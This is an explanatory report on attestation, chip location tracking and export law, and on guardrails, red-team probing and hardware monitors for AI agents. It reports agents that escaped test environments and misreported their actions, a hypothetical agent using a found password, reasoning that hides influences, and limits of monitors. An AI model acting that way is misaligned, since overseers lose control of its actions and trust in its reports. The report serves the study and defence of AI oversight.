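The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9334 in January 2023. It names the roles in an exchange and explains what each party must trust, but it sets no message format. Its five authors included employees of Intel, Huawei and Microsoft. The IETF classes the document as informational, so nobody can certify a product against it. A related format for publishing the expected measurements was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

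Chipmakers lead this work more clearly than they lead any of the safety pledges, and they contribute knowledge of their own hardware that model developers lack. But their biggest customers have a lot of influence. The four founders of Caliptra decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). If each has one vote, AMD and Nvidia can't win without Google or Microsoft. SemiAnalysis talked to engineers on the project and concluded in *Caliptra* that Google and Microsoft would require the specification in chips supplied to their data centres. Such a requirement from a large buyer may spread a specification more than a voluntary commitment would.

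### Uses for AI safety

The most direct use of attestation is protecting weights from theft. RFC 9334 includes a case much like the exchange above, in which a manufacturer releases the key to a model only after the customer's device passes attestation. A dishonest administrator at the cloud company would then find only encrypted files. The developer would still have to guard against its own employees, some of whom control the verifier or the original weights, and stop customers from distilling the model. This use has no value for open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

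Confidential computing could also help with outside testing. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a developer's unreleased model on 500 secret questions about biological weapons without letting the developer train on them, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. They can agree on a test program, load it into a protected area and check its attestation. Each side then encrypts its material and sends it to the program, which runs the test and signs a short result, such as a score with the hashes of the model and the questions.

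*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes audits of this kind, in which users as well as auditors can verify the result. The developer and the evaluator both have to read the test program carefully, because a program that printed the weights would expose them even if it ran inside a protected area. Releasing the model's full answers would help the evaluator investigate a surprising score, but it could also reveal the questions to the developer or dangerous information to the evaluator's staff. The same method could let an evaluator study a model's internal calculations, which a chatbot's ordinary interface doesn't show.

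The signed hash could then show that the public is getting the model that passed the test. A user's software would request an attestation from the developer's server and compare the hash of the weights in it with the one in the test result. The accelerator's measurements cover firmware and settings, so the software in the virtual machine would have to measure the weights as it loaded them. It would also have to measure the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model, since these can change the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

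Users would need to check every server they connected to, because a developer could otherwise run the tested model on a few machines and something else on the rest. Frequent updates also complicate checking, because even a harmless update, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, changes the hash. An auditor would have to test each version again or decide which changes were too small to matter. None of the pledges described earlier requires proof that the tested and deployed models are the same, though the auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord could ask for it.

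### What attestation can't establish

A matching hash shows which software a machine loaded, but that software may still behave badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have passed attestation if their models were the ones OpenAI intended to run. Start-up measurements also don't cover what happens later, so if an attacker exploits a flaw in a running program, the record will usually still show the approved version.

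These checks also depend on the vendor's keys. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise a device's keys or the factory process that installs them. The Caliptra specification leaves factory security to the manufacturer. Nvidia itself certifies the accelerator, signs its firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Customers can run the comparison on their own machines, but they still rely on Nvidia's data. If a thief or a government obtained Nvidia's signing keys, altered firmware could pass every check in the exchange above.

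*Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence on hardware providers. Caliptra reduces it a little by allowing both the manufacturer and the device's owner to sign firmware, so a stolen manufacturer's key isn't enough to install a false update. Open designs also help, though an outsider can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published circuit.

Researchers have also reported that people with physical access to a machine can successfully attack its confidential-computing hardware. Intel and AMD have generally responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks and that customers should rely on the data centre's physical security. Caliptra's designers likewise exclude attacks that involve opening the chip's package, although they consider less invasive ones. These limits are reasonable for a bank that rents from a large cloud company and mainly fears a dishonest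 administrator working remotely. They are much less reassuring when the machine's owner is the suspect, as when a government wants to check another country's data centre or find out whether an exported chip is where its buyer claims.

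## Checking where chips are and what they compute

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. To enforce the restrictions, officials need to know where a chip is long after Nvidia or AMD sold it, often after the buyer has resold it. Many lawmakers want chips to have features that help officials locate them. Some researchers also want chips to reveal or limit what their owners compute. Nvidia has opposed parts of these proposals while building some of the technology for them.

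### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of the advanced chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank CNAS, estimated that the 2024 total was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but about fewer chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Nvidia denied knowing about the scheme (Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the office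 of Senator Mike Rounds counts at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each.

Reporters have looked most closely at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That figure covers purchases, not diversions, and C4ADS could identify only $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Nvidia says it had stopped selling to the company five months earlier.

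Imports into Malaysia don't prove that anything later reached China. But Bloomberg also found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that they had first gone to a Malaysian customer it did not name (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and denies wrongdoing.

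Nvidia responded in October that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays the statement from MIT Technology Review. The statement covers only the diversion that investigators have found, and there may be more because smugglers try to avoid detection.

### Measuring distance by the speed of light

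A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, can check roughly where a chip is. It sends the chip a nonce to sign, as a verifier does in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, so the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ c·t/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the measured time. The 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 km. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, it allows about 100 km.

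Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark there in 4 milliseconds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the chip must be within 600 km of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through fibre. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, so it might be in Shenzhen or in Singapore behind a congested network. Since congestion can delay a reply, the landmark should repeat the test and keep the fastest time.

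The verifier should assume the reply travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, even where the network is fibre, because a smuggler could send it by radio, which is nearly as fast. The time the chip takes to compute its reply also makes it seem farther away. If it needs 10 milliseconds to produce a signature, a chip in the next room could appear to be 1,500 km away. To avoid this delay, a designer can have the chip use its slow signature beforehand to agree on a temporary secret with the landmark, then answer the timed challenge with a much quicker calculation.

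Confirming that a chip is outside China is harder in countries close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. That is possible only if the landmark is close to the chip and the reply takes almost no time to compute.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that chip designers could verify chips' locations with software alone. It estimated that setting up a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, which is trivial compared with the value of the chips. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

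### How a smuggler could cheat

If a smuggler has a computer in Singapore forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the detour adds a delay he can't avoid, and the chip fails the test. To pass, he would have to extract the chip's private key and install it on the computer in Singapore, which could then answer by itself. Each chip has its own key, so he would have to repeat this for every chip he moved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they are a cheap deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This seems right unless somebody finds a flaw that exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips.

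Other methods of finding a chip are much weaker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes mandatory tracking, points out that users can easily fake a location that the device reports or that a verifier infers from the network's layout. It also objects that nobody has tested chip geolocation at scale, an objection that also applies to timing.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative to tracking in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they can still reach each other. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to keep them in contact. The method reveals less to outsiders, but it can't show whether a whole data centre has moved.

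The easiest way to defeat any of these checks is to disconnect the chip from the internet, so a scheme has to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. If 2% of the chips in a data centre of 10,000 are down for repairs in a given week, 200 will not respond, and the theft of 50 more might go unnoticed. But repaired chips come back online, so after a few months an inspector could ask the owner to produce the chips that still weren't responding.

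### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that it couldn't locate its chips without entirely new technology, and that smugglers could easily fool the tracking anyway, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor, as relayed by Freedom Bunker. By December 2025, however, Nvidia had built an optional update that uses the chips' confidential-computing features and could indicate which country they are in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the update estimates location partly from network delays.

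The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's own product supports his account.

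Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. A small program that customers install on their servers sends measurements to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) presents it mainly as a way to find overheating, faulty memory and idle chips, and publishes the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. Fleet Intelligence works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it offers attestation only for the two newer generations, so it is harder to be sure which Hopper chip the measurements come from.

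Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the tool was unlikely to work against smuggling while operators could decline it, because smugglers will not volunteer to be tracked. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. It reportedly began by requiring enrolment from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the software to show American export officials where their chips are.

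The software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for its latest quarter would buy about 2.4 million processors at about $45,000 each, the customs value of Megaspeed's GB300s, so the covered chips amount to roughly 4% of one quarter's sales. This estimate is crude because the revenue includes networking equipment and other products. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The requirement also doesn't cover a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider.

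AMD and Intel don't appear to have announced a comparable location tool. Google reportedly uses a similar method to track its TPUs across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Google owns both the chips and the data centres, so it doesn't have to persuade a customer to install anything.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It would apply to AMD and other American chip designers as well as Nvidia. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes.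 The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the defence bill in June, gives a good idea of what the Act would do, though the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Instead of a timing-based location check, the department could accept regular audits at the customer's site, or periodic statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that all its chips are accounted for.

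This flexibility is sensible, because a data centre run by Microsoft needs less watching than one run by an unknown company. But it could also weaken the law. Rehman (2026) observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections and doesn't say they must be unannounced, so an owner who was warned could borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Rehman says she isn't a legal expert, but this point doesn't depend on legal expertise. She also notes that the 2025 version gave the department 180 days, not a year.

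If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, the department must report its recommendations by about late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by late December. The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would probably miss most chips already overseas. The department could also waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much and other export powers could not deal with foreign rivals.

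Two of the Act's less prominent provisions, both optional in the June text, may matter as much as the choice of mechanism. One would let the final rule require companies to tell the government whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, which would cover chips that stop responding. The other would let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

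### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. The chips would pass every location check, because they would be where their owner claimed. Such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

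On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict remote access to US AI chips abroad. Exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

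The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 750 of them. This still leaves room for large training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. A company with 750 H100s could supply that many hours in about 155 days. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a customer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

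Enforcement depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must identify the end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A chipmaker can't easily check these identifications, because Fleet Intelligence can report how busy an accelerator is but not which company is renting it.

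Nvidia has changed its position here too, at least in public. In January 2026 its general counsel told officials that a requirement to know cloud companies' customers would kill a deal to sell H200 chips to China, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker. In its November announcement, Nvidia said it was applying the new remote-access rule worldwide and supported a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis. In July it had warned that such a law could have "a material impact on our business" (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

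### Checking what chips compute

Researchers have proposed ways for hardware to show or limit what customers do with it, often for reasons beyond controlling exports. For instance, if governments agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size without safety tests, they would want a way to detect cheating without reading every company's code.

| Proposal | What the chip records | Who reads it | What exists | What would need new silicon |
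|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed training logs | Occasional hashes of the weights in its memory | Inspectors, who compare them with the owner's training records | Device keys and signed firmware | Perhaps nothing for a basic version; protected storage and tamper resistance for a strong one |
| Expiring licences | How much computing it has done under the current licence | The chip itself; the licensing authority sees requests for renewal | Signed firmware, and paid unlocking of features on some Intel server processors | A counter the owner can't reset, where the chip lacks one |
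| Limits on linking chips | Which other chips belong to its group | The chips in the group | Export models with slower links | Circuits that enforce a fixed group at full speed |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether the work followed an agreed set of rules | The parties to the agreement | Designs, and some components from confidential computing | A separate secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure |

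Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed the logs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Firmware would occasionally compute a hash of the weights in a chip's memory and store it. The developer would keep its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each one. The inspector would then rerun short stretches of the training to check that the records were genuine.

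The inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 200 of them (2%) took part in a secret training run. If she picks 100 at random, the chance of missing all 200 is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If she picks 200, it falls below 2%. This assumes that each chip in the secret run logged at least one hash during it and that the data centre declared all its chips. Smuggled chips would not be declared, so checking what chips compute also requires checking where they are.

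The other schemes act in advance. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined "offline licensing", in which a regulator signs a licence that lets one specific chip do a fixed amount of computing. The chip counts its work and stops when the allowance runs out, unless its owner obtains another licence. A smuggled chip would run for a few weeks or months and then become useless. The owner can bring a new licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, and disconnecting it doesn't get around the limit.

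The RAND report also discusses letting chips communicate at high speed only within a fixed group. Chips working together to train a model with 100 billion parameters might have to exchange 200 gigabytes of updates at each step, which takes 4 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second and 200 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. A customer could still run the chips in small groups for ordinary work, but would struggle to combine thousands of them.

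Better software has weakened this idea. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that, in their tests, a training method called DiLoCo needed about 500 times less communication than the usual method. If that held for a larger model, the average delay per step in the example would fall from 200 seconds to 0.4 seconds. Link limits have also been tried. After the first American export rules in 2022, Nvidia sold China chips with slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them.

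Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious of the four. In the design by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025), a secure processor sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It checks the accelerator's work against rules that the parties to an agreement have approved, such as a cap on the computing used to train one model. It could then give the other parties a signed statement that the owner had complied, without revealing the model. The parties could also change the rules later without replacing the chips. The design would not help with accelerators already in use, and each side would have to trust a processor that the other side may have helped to build.

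*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, CNAS, 2024) was more optimistic. It found that commercial chips already contained much of the technology for such mechanisms, but warned that this technology needed strengthening against a capable state with the chips in its possession. No chipmaker is known to sell an accelerator that uses any of these schemes to verify compliance with AI rules. The Chip Security Act might eventually prompt a chipmaker to do so, because it tells the Commerce Department to study stronger protection against unauthorised use. The department would have two years for that study and another two to impose any requirement, so changes to the chips themselves might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030.

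### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a weaker accelerator made for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had called for tracking chips, and the regulator said that experts believed Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this. In a post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, promised no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them into chips would help hackers.

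The Clipper chip is a good precedent for Reber's argument. The American government promoted it in the 1990s to encrypt phone calls, and would have held a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen to calls when legally authorized. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law says that only one commercial phone used the chip. A secret way into a product weakens it for everyone, because nobody can ensure that only the right people find it.

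A timing-based location check has little in common with the Clipper chip. It doesn't give anyone access to data or let anyone switch the chip off, and it uses a signing function that the chip already has. It does add software that attackers could probe, and a central record of the world's accelerators would be worth stealing. But Fleet Intelligence creates a similar risk, and it sends Nvidia much more information about a customer's machines than a timing test would. Nvidia's security objection to tracking is hard to reconcile with its decision to require that product.

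Expiring licences, by contrast, are a kill switch in practice, because whoever issues them can disable a chip by refusing to renew, even if the chip switches itself off. Anyone who stole the signing key could give smuggled chips unlimited licences, and an attack on the licensing authority could stop hospitals' and banks' chips from working. Supporters of these schemes have to show that the benefits outweigh these risks.

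The Chip Security Act doesn't ask for such a switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors. That overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it should be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware. The clause isn't a ban, but it would give Nvidia a strong argument in court against a rule that required a kill switch.

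The effect on foreign buyers is harder to judge. China's government discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the summons, when no tracking law existed, though it also wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf might turn to Huawei if they thought Washington was watching their data centres. But the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* argues that verification could make trade with partners easier while protecting privacy. The June text supports this a little, since it would have the department consider looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms. A country that now needs a licence for every shipment might be better off with looser limits and a test that reveals only a chip's approximate location.

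Even without tracking, officials can look for smuggled chips using customs records, on-site inspections and informants. The Senate has also passed a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines their information produces, and Bloomberg used trade records to follow Megaspeed's imports. But these methods usually detect smuggling after the chips have gone, and inspectors can visit only a few sites. Huang said of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", yet Bloomberg later reported that the sales Nvidia had disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short. An automatic check would not have stopped a determined smuggler, but it could have shown much sooner which chips had stopped responding.

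Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects, according to Infobae. Under the Chip Security Act, officials could find out that a chip had gone missing, but the chip would still work for whoever had it. Foster's proposal would go further by letting the government stop the chip from working, a capability that Nvidia has promised never to build into its products.

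## Software guardrails and hardware monitors for AI agents

Nvidia's promise concerned switches that a government or Nvidia itself could use against a customer's chips, but the company has no objection to switches that the customer controls. In September 2026 it launched a system that cuts off an AI agent that exceeds its operator's limits. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes the system as a safety net for particular agents, not a universal off switch for AI.

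The full system needs Nvidia's hardware, unlike the company's older safety tools, NeMo Guardrails and garak. Those tools work on a model's input and output text, in the upper layers of the computing stack, where a chipmaker has no special advantage.

### One request through NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails sits between a model and its users and applies checks called rails. The company that runs the application chooses the rails and writes their rules. Suppose a hosting company offers a support chatbot to customers with mail servers. An administrator pastes in part of a server log and asks whether somebody has broken in and how to fix the vulnerability.

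1. An input rail reads the message before the chatbot's model does. It might ask a separate model whether the message breaks the company's policy, and it can hide personal data such as the email addresses in the log.
2. A dialogue rail compares the message with sample requests that the company has written. If the closest match is a report of a possible break-in, the chatbot follows the steps for that case, such as asking for the customer's account number.
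3. The chatbot searches the company's manuals for help. A retrieval rail can remove a passage that mentions another customer.
4. If the model wants to use a tool, perhaps to look up which version of the software the server runs, an execution rail checks what goes into the tool and what comes out.
5. An output rail reads the draft answer. If the draft contains a working exploit, the user gets a refusal in its place.

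The input rail could easily make a mistake here, because the log of a break-in is full of attack commands. Measuring a guardrail's errors therefore takes two numbers, the share of harmful requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Traian Rebedea, Razvan Dinu and colleagues at Nvidia reported both in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023). With GPT-3.5 Turbo, input and output rails together raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to about 99%, while blocking 2% of helpful requests.

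Even with a 2% error rate, most blocked requests can be harmless. If the chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day and 20 are harmful, the rails would stop nearly all of the 20 but also about 200 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocked requests would come from people like the administrator. The figures are also three years old and come from the software's own developers. Recent independent tests that report wrongly blocked requests are hard to find, which is a gap for a tool that companies use to protect customer-facing products.

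### What garak tests

Guardrails operate while a model is in use. Nvidia's *How Agentic AI Enables the Next Leap in Cybersecurity* also recommends testing before deployment, because an agent's output can trigger further actions. Nvidia's open-source tool for this testing, garak, checks a model for known weaknesses.

Garak sends the model sets of prompts called probes, each aimed at one weakness. One probe asks for code to do an ordinary task, and garak checks whether that code uses software packages that don't exist. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and a criminal who publishes malware under one of those names can infect the computer of anyone who runs the code.

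A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak can send each prompt several times. A detector program then marks each answer as a pass or a failure. For invented packages, the detector can compare the names in the code with a list of real packages. Offensive language and dangerous advice are harder to recognise, so their detectors rely on another model or on telltale phrases, and both methods make mistakes. If garak sends 40 prompts five times each and 30 of the 200 answers name a package that doesn't exist, the model has a pass rate of 85% on that probe.

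Nvidia has used garak to measure the effect of its own safety training, and reports that an open-weight model's resilience score rose from 56% to 63% with no measurable loss of accuracy. But this score is the percentage of probes on which the model does better than average, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. If most models fail a probe nine times in ten, a model that fails it eight times in ten is above average and gets full credit.

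A high pass rate also leaves a lot untested. Garak can find only the weaknesses that somebody has written a probe for, and because the probes are public, a developer can train a model to pass them. The test also usually covers the model by itself, and a model that gives harmless answers there may still do damage as an agent with passwords, tools and private documents.

### The Open Agent Safety Platform

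Nvidia's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, has found that many of the worst problems lie in what agents can access. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the team describes four faults that recurred over six months of assessments: missing access controls, tools that let an agent run any code, no restrictions on outgoing network traffic, and passwords stored in plain text. It also warns that attackers routinely defeat guardrails that consist of instructions to a model, or of one model judging another. A better-behaved model would help, as would an environment that limits the effects of bad behaviour.

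The Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia announced on 28 September 2026, is an attempt to build a sandbox for AI agents. Nvidia (2026) compares today's agents to the web pages of the 1990s, which could steal information or infect a computer. Browser makers put each page in a sandbox rather than rely on web developers to behave well. Nvidia argues that agents need the same treatment because agents at several laboratories had recently escaped from test environments and some had misreported what they did. It blames this behaviour on a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions rather than any single new capability.

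This is a good argument for independent controls, but the comparison is limited because a web page can usually do its job without touching the rest of the computer. An agent is useful because it can read files, change settings and contact other services, so its operator has to make openings in the sandbox and decide which ones are safe.

Nvidia's post sets out five principles. Operators should be able to verify their policies, and the controls should run where the agent can't reach them. A monitor should sit on the agent's path to its model. An agent should get more authority as its reasoning becomes more visible. Laboratories, businesses and hardware companies should share responsibility.

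The principle about reasoning is the least reliable of these, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hints to test questions. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An operator who gives an agent more freedom because its reasoning looks sensible could be making a mistake.

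The platform's two main products are OpenShell, a sandbox with permissions that the operator writes, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 data processing unit. In Nvidia's full design, agents run on its Vera processors, their models run on its Rubin accelerators, and the BlueField-4 sits between them. Customers can use OpenShell without Sentry, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

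### One forbidden request

The agent in the first section was told to repair a mail server and found a colleague's password in an old file. Suppose it tries to use the password on a supplier's server. Its operator has written a policy that lets it read and change the mail server's settings and download updates from one website. OpenShell permits only what the policy allows, so the agent isn't allowed to connect to the supplier's server.

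OpenShell consists of a gateway that manages the sandboxes, a supervisor, and the sandboxes themselves. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, an agent can reach the network only through the supervisor. When the agent tries to connect to the supplier, the supervisor finds no rule that allows the connection and refuses it. This works even if the agent is convinced that the login is legitimate, because the supervisor's decision doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

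The agent can request extra access. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its Slack messaging service so that a person can approve or reject these requests there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). That person might get a persuasive message about an urgent repair. To decide well, they would need to see which server the agent wants to reach and whether the repair requires it.

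Now suppose that a flaw in the sandbox lets the connection out anyway. It still has to pass through the BlueField-4, where a part of Sentry called DOCA Tower intercepts it. Nvidia (2026) describes Tower as a proxy, which means that it receives each message, inspects it and only then sends it on. To read encrypted messages, Tower ends the agent's encrypted connection itself. It then compares the request with the operator's rules and blocks it. (Some of these details come from an AI-generated summary that Nvidia prints above the post, with a warning to verify it.)

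DOCA Argus, another part of Sentry, reads parts of the main machine's memory from outside that machine. Nvidia's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service*, a guide to Argus on BlueField hardware, explains that this gives Argus a live view of activity in containers, which are packages of software that run in isolation from the rest of the machine. For example, Argus might detect that a program the operator never approved has started running, and Sentry could then quarantine the agent.

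Quarantine can cut the agent off from its model as well as from the supplier. An agent relies on its model to choose each step, so it can't plan anything new without the model. But a script the agent had already started might keep running on the main machine until the operator or some other control stopped it.

Sentry also keeps a tamper-evident record on the BlueField-4 of the agent's activity. This could help companies preserve the evidence that the draft SAFE rules call for. The harness normally supplies most of that evidence, but it runs on the same machine as the agent. A monitor on the path to the model could keep a separate copy of much of the evidence where the agent can't reach it. This is one of the clearer cases where a hardware company can add something that a model developer would struggle to provide with software alone.

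### Why the monitor has its own processor

Ordinary security software runs on the machine it protects, so an intruder who takes control of the operating system can switch the software off or feed it false information. A data processing unit has its own processor, memory and operating system, so an intruder who controls the main machine doesn't automatically control a monitor running on the unit. Nvidia says BlueField's monitoring and rules keep working even if the main machine is compromised.

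Whether an intruder on the main machine can interfere with the monitor depends on how the operator sets up the card. If the main machine has permission to change the card's settings, an intruder may gain that permission too. The card also runs its own software, which can have flaws, and its administrators can change the rules. Running the monitor on a separate processor makes it harder to reach. HotHardware quotes Nvidia describing Sentry's data as "tamper-proof", which is too strong if it means nobody could ever interfere.

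A monitor on the network card also misses some activity. If the agent and its model run on the same desktop machine, the traffic between them may never cross the network. Argus inspects memory, but Nvidia also sells confidential computing, which protects a virtual machine's memory from everything outside it. A company that wants both features would have to find out whether Argus can inspect a confidential virtual machine and, if it can, whether the company's customers accept that.

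Judging whether an agent's actions are right is harder than seeing what they are. Suppose the operator allows an agent to email customers, and the agent sends 3,000 of them the wrong price. Every connection is permitted and every program is approved, so the access rules would not block the emails. Sentry can use AI models to look for behaviour that departs from an agent's purpose, and one of them might detect the mistake. But such a model is also a guardrail, with the same two kinds of error as the guardrails in a chatbot. Running it on a separate processor protects it from tampering but does not make it more accurate.

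### The claim about milliseconds

Nvidia claims that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent in milliseconds. HotHardware noted at the launch that there were few details about what this meant, and no independent measurement appears to have been published since. The figure could cover only the time between a decision to stop an agent and the end of its connection, or it could also include the time Sentry takes to detect a problem, which would be a much stronger claim.

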